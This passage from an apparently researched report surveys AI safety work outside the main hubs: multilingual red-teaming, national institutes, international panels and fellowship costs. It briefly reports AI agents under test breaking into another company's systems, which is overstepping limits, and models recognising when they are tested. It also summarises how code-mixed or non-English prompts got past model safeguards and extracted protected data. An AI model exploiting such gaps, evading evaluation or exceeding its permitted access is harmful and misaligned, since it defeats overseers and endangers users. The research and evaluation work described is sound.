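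The exercise could not have found a danger peculiar to East Africa, because the Kenyan team used prompts that other people had written. The network's next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email as well as answer questions, in nine languages including Kiswahili. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the Kenyan team wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The other 69 fraud tasks came from existing public datasets. Ten tasks are too few to establish much, but writing them gave the Kenyan team a say in which dangers the exercise tested.

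Segun and colleagues, one of whom contributed to the exercise, want test suites in more than 25 African languages as part of an early warning system. Translating the existing prompts into those languages would be quickest, but it would repeat the problems with the man from Yokohama.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

The Singapore challenge came closer to letting local people choose the questions. In November 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people took part online in December. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model built in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. The organisers asked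 them to write as ordinary users would and not to attack the models.

Before the event, experts from each country ranked the kinds of bias that worried them most. The organisers started with a widely used American benchmark that has nine categories, including race, religion and disability. India's experts ranked caste first, which is not in the benchmark. Five of the nine countries prioritised prejudice about the region a person comes from, also missing from the benchmark. Vietnam's experts were concerned about bias against the young, since older people there are more respected.

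At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators agreed that 1,335 were. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives a success rate of 49.2% in English and 67.2% in the regional languages, and describes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The percentages are shares of the flagged answers, not all answers, so they do not measure how often the models failed. IMDA's own staff marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the answers in that country's language, so their standards may have differed. Participants also wrote different prompts for each model and were presumably more inventive in their own languages. IMDA acknowledges the last two problems and calls the results indicative.

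The individual examples are better evidence of what local people contribute. A participant asked a model, in English, for a conversation between three Singaporean men in prison, one for gambling, one for drunkenness and one for drugs. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. These pairings match stereotypes in Singapore, but a grader in California could see nothing wrong with the dialogue. Translation would not have helped, because the text was already in English.

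In another case, a user asked in Hindi where in India a neighbour who cooked smelly food came from, and the model named the state of Uttar Pradesh. Some of the flagged answers are less convincing. IMDA notes that a model asked which of two groups commits more crime might simply pick the one listed first. Nobody had tested this by reversing the order.

A second challenge in 2026 dealt with a more practical harm, the leaking of private data. More than 80 people from 14 countries, now including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, tested simulated apps. In the most striking result, one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 attempts at different techniques to extract protected data in English, but got it from the same app immediately in Khmer, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). This result comes from one person and one app, and the participant may have used what they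 learned in the first language when testing the second. The gap is still large enough to deserve a proper study, because a Cambodian bank or clinic could be using a similar app.

### MiJaBench and the question of who is protected

In Brazil, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás asked whether models protect some groups better than others. Most safety tests put all hateful content in one category, so a good score for protecting one group can hide a bad score for another. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 prompts that try to obtain hateful text about 16 minority groups, with about 26,000 in English and 18,000 in Portuguese. The team ran the prompts on 14 models, including several sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

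The main measure is the defence rate, the share of prompts to which the model gives a safe response. The rates were low, as expected for prompts designed to defeat safeguards: 28% for GPT-4o mini, 24% for the largest Gemma and 16% for the largest Qwen. Within a single model, the rate varied by up to 42% between the groups attacked. It was generally highest for prompts attacking Black people and was among the lowest for prompts attacking people with disabilities.

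Larger models were often safer overall, but their protection varied more between groups. The average defence rate rose from 2% in the smallest version of Qwen to 16% in the largest. In the largest version, the rate was 31% for Black people but only 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for those with physical disabilities. Brito and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to recognise the prejudices Americans discuss most, without teaching them a general idea of what makes a text hateful.

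The defence rate varied more by group than by language. Across the models, the rate for Black people was 12.3 points above the average in English and 4.9 points above it in Portuguese. For people with disabilities, it was 8.1 points below the average in English and 4.1 points below it in Portuguese. The groups ranked similarly in both languages, with smaller gaps in Portuguese, although the English and Portuguese sets do not cover all the same groups.

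The local contribution is harder to isolate in the Brazilian study than in Singapore, because Qwen 3, a language model from China, wrote the final prompts and three AI judges marked the answers. The Brazilian researchers did start from Portuguese material instead of translating English, since an insult in one language may mean nothing in another. They also included immigrants, the elderly and Brazil's indigenous peoples. Three bilingual experts marked 2,112 answers by hand, and the AI judges' majority verdict agreed with them on 91.3% of the English answers and 89.6% of the Portuguese ones. With agreement that high, local reviewers have less to correct than the Japanese results would suggest.

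A team in London could have discovered the uneven protection using English alone. But it was the Brazilian team that built a test large enough to measure it, perhaps because its members were less inclined to take American categories for granted. This is some reason to spread research more widely, but it has little to do with language skills.

### Mixed languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, and testing each language separately misses this. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together several studies, mostly by the same group, which is based largely in India. In one study, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English, about 69% in mixed language, and more than 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases. The failures also occurred in text that ordinary users had written.

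The weakness with mixed Hindi and English is probably the best example of a serious problem that local researchers were well placed to notice. People in Kolkata or Delhi hear the two languages mixed every day, but a test designer in Berkeley working through a list of languages may not think to test the mixture. The size of the effect needs confirmation from other teams and on newer models.

Banerjee and colleagues also report that corrections to a model's factual knowledge made in English often fail to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer could therefore fix a problem, confirm the fix in English and leave the problem in place for hundreds of millions of people.

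### Whether developers changed anything

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, discussed both the joint exercise and the first Singapore challenge in its guidance on testing for severe risks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The guidance covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as well as cyberattacks. It treats cultural blind spots as relevant to these dangers but says the connection needs more research.

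The joint exercise has been cited in guidance, but neither Mistral nor Google is known to have altered a model after it. The institutes kept the results anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell which company's model did worse in Kiswahili, and it is harder to ask either company about fixes. Anonymity may have been sensible for a first attempt meant mainly to improve the methods, but it removed most of the public pressure on the developers.

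The Singapore organisers had agreements with the companies whose models they tested, so the findings could reach people able to act on them. IMDA planned to turn the data into a benchmark that developers could use to check new models. No resulting change to any of the four models is known.

The researchers have also shown that repairs are possible. Brito's team retrained a small Llama model on examples of safe answers, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. Its defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%. The team did not check whether the retrained model had also begun to refuse harmless questions, and a model can easily improve its score by refusing more often. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that improved safety in ten languages by adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both repairs are cheap enough for a university,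 but users of commercial models benefit only if the companies adopt them.

A developer could show whether outside testers influenced its work by publishing the failures they reported, the date of each fix and the failure rate afterwards in the same language. Without such records, nobody outside a company would know if it had quietly fixed some of these problems.

### Whether hub laboratories could do this themselves

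The obvious objection is that Claude 3.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini are far behind the best systems of late 2026, which handle many more languages well. Gaps in ability between languages already vary by task. *Beyond English Benchmarks* (Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,892 Brazilian medical cases in Portuguese and English. The models were 7.5 to 12.1 points more accurate in English at retrieving a diagnosis, but most showed no clear gap in recommending examinations or planning treatment. Diseases endemic to Brazil were easier for the models than other diseases.

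Better medical skill does not necessarily make a model safer, however. A model that understands Khmer better may recognise more harmful requests in Khmer, but it can also carry them out more competently. The Qwen 3 results show that a larger model can improve its average score while leaving some people poorly protected. Newer models may well have closed many of these gaps, but finding out requires rerunning the tests, preferably with prompts the developers have not seen.

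Laboratories in the hub cities can also hire people who speak the languages. This worked up to a point in the joint exercise, where Canada's institute provided the reviewers for Farsi and Cantonese. The Farsi reviewer caught details that the AI judge had missed, including advice to confront a neighbour who was making illegal guns. A Kenyan living in London could probably have marked the Kiswahili answers as well as someone in Nairobi.

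Hiring works less well for deciding what to test. The Canadian team translated its prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which is why Eliot's copyright became a problem. Someone who left Nairobi ten years ago may not know this year's mobile-money scams. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of its challenge because people who knew both the language and the culture well enough were hard to find and needed training. A hub laboratory would face the same difficulty in every country and would need local partners to overcome it.

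Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A developer could give the same model and budget to two teams, one in London with hired Kiswahili speakers and one in Nairobi, and ask each to design its own evaluation. If the Nairobi team found serious failures that the London team missed, that would be much better evidence for distributed research than any of these exercises provides.

The last objection is that language tests can miss serious dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. It also discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Asking a chatbot harmful questions in Telugu reveals very little about that risk. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger has good reason to put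 most of the money into other research.

Language matters more for deliberate misuse. A safeguard against helping with a biological weapon is unreliable if it fails in any language the model understands. Language also matters for supervision, because developers increasingly rely on AI systems to check other AI systems' work. The AI judge that passed half of one model's unacceptable Japanese answers was doing a simple form of this checking.

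## Government institutes and international panels

A Kenyan team marked the Kiswahili answers in the joint testing exercise because Kenya's government belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes. No other African government does. Since 2024, countries outside the main hubs have gained places in several official bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations, and a few have announced institutes of their own. Their presence has grown, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what these bodies test, write or decide.

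### Kenya's seat in the network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), the members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income member, and neither India nor Brazil belongs.

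Kenya joined the AI safety network without having an institute. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the first meeting (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*).

Kenya's weakness is computing power. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the network has agreed on good practice for automated evaluations. But Segun and colleagues point out that African groups find complex automated tests of the most advanced models hard to run because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Kenya can contribute more when a test needs people who know Kiswahili and local fraud, and it gained a little influence by writing some of the network's fraud tasks.

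The Kenyan testers have little backing at home. The International Science Council (2026) reports that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. If the team found a serious failure unrelated to personal data in a commercial chatbot, it is unclear which official could make the company fix it.

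### What the African survey measured

The finding that only 26.8% of African states showed concrete activity on AI safety comes from the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries and 19 subjects, including "safety, accuracy and reliability". Researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks such as strategies and laws, other government actions, and work by organisations outside government. Segun and colleagues counted a country as active if it had evidence of any one kind, and 11 of the 41 African countries in the index did. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on safety, accuracy and reliability.

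This test is generous, since a country could pass it through the work of a single charity even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence. Its government framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI plan and more research on reliability. Morocco's evidence included a report on AI and citizenship from its human rights council.

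The index could also have missed work that ministries did not publish, and it left out about a quarter of the African Union's 55 members. The 26.8% figure is therefore a rough guide to the share of African countries that had begun to discuss the subject by 2024. Far fewer would have been able to test a model.

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute and a yearly forum under the African Union. The university hub in Cape Town opened after they collected their evidence, but it is not a government body.

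### India's projects and its missing institute

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would have a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities and companies join a central body and take on projects. The government had already told the upper house of parliament that it had chosen some projects, on subjects such as reducing bias, auditing algorithms and machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

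It is unclear whether India's AI safety institute exists yet. In March, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work. In October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme behind the institute, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow once the government had formally constituted the institute (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the magazine was describing the projects. India seems to be funding research teams before it has finished setting up the institute meant to connect them.

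Lack of money is probably not the main reason. The IndiaAI Mission has an allocation of ₹10,300 crore, or about $1.1 billion, over five years, but it spent only ₹19 crore in 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government then cut the next year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends both budgets in full, it will have used less than a fifth of its allocation in three years. It is unclear how much of this money is for the safety institute or how many staff the institute will have. Over 85% of the mission's computing subsidies have gone towards building Indian generative models, which suggests that these are its priority.

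At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. That is a fair criticism of a national institute that the government announced nearly two years ago, but it seems harsh on Indian researchers, who did much of the work on how safeguards fail in mixed Hindi and English.

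The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that an institute would help India keep its place in international talks on AI safety. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) made a similar case, warning that other countries would otherwise define AI safety for the developing world. Shrivastava objected to China and the United States making the rules by themselves, after their leaders met in September and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. But those two governments took part because their companies build the most advanced systems, and an Indian testing institute would probably not have got India invited.

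### Eswatini's standards centre

On 27 October 2026, the standards authority of Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of little more than a million people, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence with a company called AICE Africa. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the authority provides the institution and its knowledge of standards, and AICE Africa provides technical work and training. The partners announced no budget or staff numbers.

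The centre will start by modernising the authority with an AI platform for handling certificates and inspections, which is useful office work but not safety research. Training for auditors and regulators is due to follow. A proposed laboratory would test AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages and conditions. The partners may also certify AI systems one day, but they say this depends on proven test methods, qualified people and accreditation. Their caution is sensible, because a certificate from a body that cannot properly test a system would give buyers false confidence.

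A standards authority has an advantage over a new research institute because companies and ministries already deal with it. But AICE Africa could have a conflict of interest if it also advised companies whose products the centre certified, so the two partners will need rules for this before they certify anything.

Brazil's institute remains a proposal, and there is no work to judge.

### A network of researchers from the Global South

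Most poorer countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, gave this as a reason for starting the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which she launched at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. She argued that independent organisations close to where people use AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss. The other founders are a responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps.

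Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects planned for the network's first year. Members would build multilingual benchmarks, classify harms related to gender, and help governments set conditions when they buy AI systems. They would also study how to evaluate AI's effects on jobs, and test whether language models are useful to doctors and other health workers.

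Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why the health project could matter. A pregnant woman whose waters break may need urgent care, but the local phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI health adviser that interpreted the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A native speaker would notice the problem at once, and the network could turn many such examples into a test for any system that a health ministry is considering buying.

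The network's budget and staff are unclear, and it is too early to expect much output. Its founders have had support from the industry they want to evaluate. The Global Center on AI Governance's annual report lists projects under the names of Google and Meta, and Microsoft promised at the launch to invest in infrastructure and share data. Evaluators need companies' data, and there is no sign that any company has interfered, but the network would be more credible if it published its funding and let its members release critical results without a company's approval.

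At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, also said that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and that he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. Their number has grown since. In July, a Kenyan university became a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI skills (JKUAT, 2026). Launch events for these networks could easily take up much of the same few experts' time.

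### Who writes the two international assessments

Two international bodies now summarise the evidence on AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The International AI Safety Report began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The 2026 edition lists Bengio and 33 other writers, and none is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, appears to be the only one from an institution outside Europe and North America. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

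Countries outside the hubs have a place on the advisory panel instead. It includes nominees from 29 countries, among them Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and India. Panel members provided "technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to do with it. African organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Equiano Institute, also reviewed drafts.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI spreads its seats much more widely. Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel's *FAQ* explains the process. Members serve as individuals and must disclose their interests, and UN officials do not review their findings.

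The nationalities in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* break down as follows by UN regional group:

| Regional group | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including North America) | 15 | 37.5% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% |

Africa's share is close to its share of the world's population. But four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, so counting by nationality overstates local research capacity, as it does for the IPCC. Counting by workplace can also be misleading. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso and helped write the African Agenda paper.

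Bissyandé's appointment is also some evidence that building research capacity can lead to panel seats. AI4D, which also pays for the Cape Town hub, reports that he and two other panel members came from its network of African laboratories. They may well have been strong candidates without AI4D's funding, but running a laboratory in the region presumably helped them get noticed.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covers a wider range of subjects than the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition included. The panel's first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, includes farming, education, human rights and child safety. A researcher in Lagos who studies biased lending software is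 more likely to find her subject in the panel's work.

Yet the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first short brief to an incident involving advanced AI, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping those agents did not guarantee control of more capable ones. The panel has members from every region, and it chose a subject that many people in Berkeley would also have chosen.

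### Seats without a veto

Governments have less power over either assessment than over the IPCC's. They help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. These powers let developing countries delay a volume in 1995.

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how the bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel and more say over who sat on it. Richer countries strongly opposed any route for government influence, and the bloc lost the argument.

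Both sides had good reasons. Government approval can weaken scientific findings, and the IPCC's pace would be far too slow for AI. The UN panel published its first report four months after its first meeting. But officials who had no part in shaping a report may feel less bound by it, and a Ugandan scientist on the panel cannot speak for Uganda. Independence from governments does not ensure independence from companies. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. One of the four, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, is also one of the panel's eight Africans.

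The United States, the most important government on this issue, has distanced itself from the panel. It asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, and the Assembly heard an objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Even if most countries accept a report from the panel, it could have little effect on the companies whose systems it describes.

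### Whether governments have used the research

Officials have received both assessments, but it is much harder to show that they acted on them. The UN panel's report, meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, came out five days before governments met for it in Geneva. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that policymakers and academics discussed the International AI Safety Report at Daystar University in Kenya in September 2026, at a presentation rather than a decision-making meeting.

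India comes closest to a case that starts with local researchers. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the IndiaAI Mission, said at the launch of the Global South network that he and his team had begun discussing the idea with Aneja months earlier. They were concerned that companies test models mostly in English, while India has 22 official languages. During the same period, his team negotiated the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, in which AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their systems and to work on multilingual benchmarks. Singh saw the network as a way to help carry out those commitments.

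The Indian government could obtain these promises because it was hosting the summit, and they address a problem that local researchers had raised. But Singh did not mention any particular study that persuaded anyone, and the team might have sought the same promises without the researchers. The promises also do not require a company to fix what it finds.

None of the institutes or networks described here appears to have documented a case in which a local researcher's finding led to a law, contract or regulatory decision. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because most of these bodies are less than two years old and nobody seems to have searched systematically. Each could help by keeping a public record of its advice and what officials do with it.

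### What a small institute can usefully do

Sceptics have a good argument against setting up more of these institutes. Testing the most advanced models takes computing power, rare skills and the cooperation of the companies. An institute in a small country has little of these, so it will mostly run other people's tests on models that institutes in London or Washington have already examined. Access to the models may also get worse. *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (Business Today, 2026) described the United States as extending its strategic controls from chips to frontier models. Open models avoid this access problem, but a country's hospitals and banks do not always use them.

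A government needs people who can understand test results even if they did not produce them. In Nigeria, for example, four combined AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. One of them would require risk assessments, but Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, find that it lacks the technical specifications to make its rules work. A small institute could write those specifications by adapting existing methods. *India's AI Safety Institute*, in *Tech Policy Press*, similarly argues that India's institute should advise policymakers as well as test systems.

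Governments can also use this expertise when they buy AI systems. At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A health ministry can create one by refusing to buy a system until the supplier shows how it performs in the languages patients speak. The ministry would need someone who could tell a good test from a bad one, but not a supercomputer. A supplier might ignore a country as small as Eswatini, so neighbouring governments would do better to agree on the same requirements.

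Expertise should also help in negotiations, though the evidence for this is weaker. Thigo told the same audience that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". If he is right, better-informed diplomats from Nairobi or Delhi will still have little to bargain with unless they act together. African governments acted together on solar geoengineering with little visible use of African research.

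The reply is stronger than the objection, but it supports a different kind of institute from the ones in London and Washington. Such an institute would employ a few testers alongside lawyers and people who know how ministries buy software. The plans for Eswatini's centre come closest to this, because they call for training regulators and auditors before certifying anything. An early sign of success would be a government contract with a testing requirement that the centre's staff had written.

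## What a trained researcher costs in different places

A fellowship place in AI safety costs about twice as much in Berkeley as in Cape Town. The cost per additional researcher may not differ by the same ratio, because some fellows never enter the field and others would have entered it without any help.

### The basic sum

A simple formula allows for both:

cost per additional researcher = C ÷ (p × q)

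The cost of each additional researcher is C ÷ (p × q), where C is what the programme spends on each participant, p is the share of participants who enter the field, and q is the share of those entrants who would not have entered otherwise. Suppose a programme spends $20,000 per participant, half of the participants enter the field, and half of those would have done so anyway. Each additional researcher then costs $20,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or $80,000.

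MATS, whose fellows work mainly in Berkeley and London, is the largest programme of its kind. In an appeal for donations, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. That comes to $51,000 for each person who enters the field, before dividing by q. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship on cooperation between AI systems planned to spend about $20,500 per fellow. If q is the same in both places, Cape Town's cost per entrant equals that of MATS when $20,500 ÷ p = $51,000, which makes p about 40%, or four of the ten fellows.

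### What the prices include

The largest known difference is in spending on computing power. MATS gave each summer 2026 fellow $12,000 for computing, along with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and travel. The Cape Town budget on Manifund set aside 2%, or about $400, though the company Lambda also provided processors. Kidd does not say whether the $40,800 figure for MATS includes computing. If it does, removing computing from both budgets raises Cape Town's cost from 40% to 56% of MATS's. If it does not, Cape Town's cost without computing is about 39% of the MATS figure.

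It makes sense to remove computing from the comparison because renting a processor costs much the same from anywhere. The gap in computing costs therefore reflects the kind of research the fellows do more than where they live. If Kidd's figure does include computing, then computing accounts for about $11,600 of the $20,300 difference between the programmes, and stipends account for another $5,600. That leaves only about $3,000 for housing, food, travel, staff and offices, where a cheaper city ought to help most.

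The Cape Town cost comes from a planned budget, and AISSA does not appear to have published what it spent. Stipends made up 46% of that budget, which is consistent with the $3,000 a month that the UCT AI Initiative advertised. The programme had fewer than the 12 to 15 fellows the organisers had hoped for, so any fixed costs were spread over fewer people.

For autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. For winter 2027, it raised the monthly stipend to $6,400 and the monthly computing budget for technical fellows to as much as $16,000. Over three months, that is $19,200 in stipend and up to $48,000 in computing, already far more than Kidd's figure for all costs.

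MATS's success rate also depends partly on funding that the $40,800 probably leaves out. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. If the extension pays $5,000 a month, six months would add an average of $22,500 per original fellow.

The table shows how much these choices matter. It assumes that MATS keeps its 80% success rate, that the $40,800 includes $12,000 for computing, and that its other costs have not changed.

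| What the comparison includes | MATS, per fellow | Cape Town, per fellow | Share Cape Town needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prices | $40,800 | $20,500 | 40% |
| No computing in either place | $28,800 | $20,100 | 56% |
| Winter 2027 stipend, no computing | $33,000 | $20,100 | 49% |
| Winter 2027 stipend, maximum technical computing | $81,000 | $20,500 | 20% |
| Published prices plus six months' extension stipends | $63,300 | $20,500 | 26% |

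Kidd's figure is also the cost of adding one fellow at an organisation that already has offices and staff. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. With around 200 fellows a year, that averages more than $100,000 each, although some of the money must have gone to extensions or later years. Kidd's lower figure is more relevant to a donor deciding whether to expand MATS. The average is more relevant to a donor considering a second MATS somewhere else, because a new organisation has to pay for its own offices and managers.

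The 80% is an average for past fellows, and an extra place would go to a lower-ranked applicant. That probably makes little difference now, because about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so the best rejected applicants must be very good.

### Who would have entered anyway

The least certain number in the formula is q. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found that none of the 17 programmes it checked, including MATS, had published a comparison with rejected applicants. The programmes rely on asking participants what would have happened if they hadn't taken part.

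Evidence is mixed on whether MATS fellows would have entered the field without the programme. The head of Apollo Research, a well-known testing organisation, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the fellowship. But in one survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people so motivated would probably have found another way in. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have done, 24% chose alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one.

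Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, so it picks the strongest applicants. In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. The formula does not count the benefit of publishing earlier.

A fellow getting a job may not add a researcher either, since the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, they mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills make someone a better researcher, whereas a reference may only help one candidate beat another. MATS warns that the survey, which had 123 respondents, probably attracted its more successful alumni.

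Cape Town may have a higher q, because a Sudanese researcher who cannot get a British or American visa has fewer alternatives. At the published prices, only 20% of its fellows would have to enter the field if its q were twice MATS's. But it accepted about one in a hundred applicants, from a pool that included people from Oxford and Stanford, and some of its fellows could surely have gone elsewhere. Assuming the same q as MATS is a reasonable starting point for the international fellows, but probably too pessimistic for the African ones.

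Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, an approach that would also suit Degrees. The outcome measured would be whether they work full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Most of this information is on public profiles, though programmes would need past applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their scores. AISSA has only ten fellows, so it would have to pool its data with other programmes.

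### Two cheaper models

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that has mostly run online, is the only one of the 17 with a published estimate of its full cost per outcome. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, looked up 101 past participants. After the camp, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

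They concluded that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, which is a direct estimate of p × q. For about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, their central estimates were $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher, and their most pessimistic was $60,000.

MATS spends $40,800 per fellow, so its cost per new researcher would exceed $30,000 even if every fellow entered the field because of it. The comparison is unfair to MATS, however, because the test for the camp was a publication, whereas most MATS alumni report working in the field. The same person may also attend the camp and then MATS, and both will count her. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are former participants. The assessment is still better evidence than a survey alone, and it suggests that the cheapest training may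 be online, since someone in Accra can take part without anybody paying for a flat in Cape Town.

The Degrees Initiative's solar geoengineering grants come to about $19,300 per researcher. They total about $5 million, or about $83,000 for each of the 60 papers the initiative had counted by December 2025. The cost per paper should fall as recently funded teams publish.

Degrees' cost per researcher is close to Cape Town's, but other institutions had already paid to train the scientists Degrees funds. If three in eight of these scientists eventually stop, as three of the first eight teams did, Degrees will have spent about $31,000 for each one who continues. But q is probably high, because hardly anyone else was offering them money to study solar geoengineering.

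The true cost is higher because these sums count only the grants. They omit the charity's staff salaries, its conferences and workshops, and the time of the two unpaid collaborators who help each team. If each collaborator gives 50 hours a year for two years, and an hour is worth $100, their time adds $20,000 per team, or about 17% of the average project's $119,000.

### Quality-adjusted research years

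A programme that produces one exceptional researcher may be worth more than a programme that produces five mediocre ones. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published models that tried to account for this by measuring programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

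The model multiplies several numbers for each year of a career and adds up the results over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

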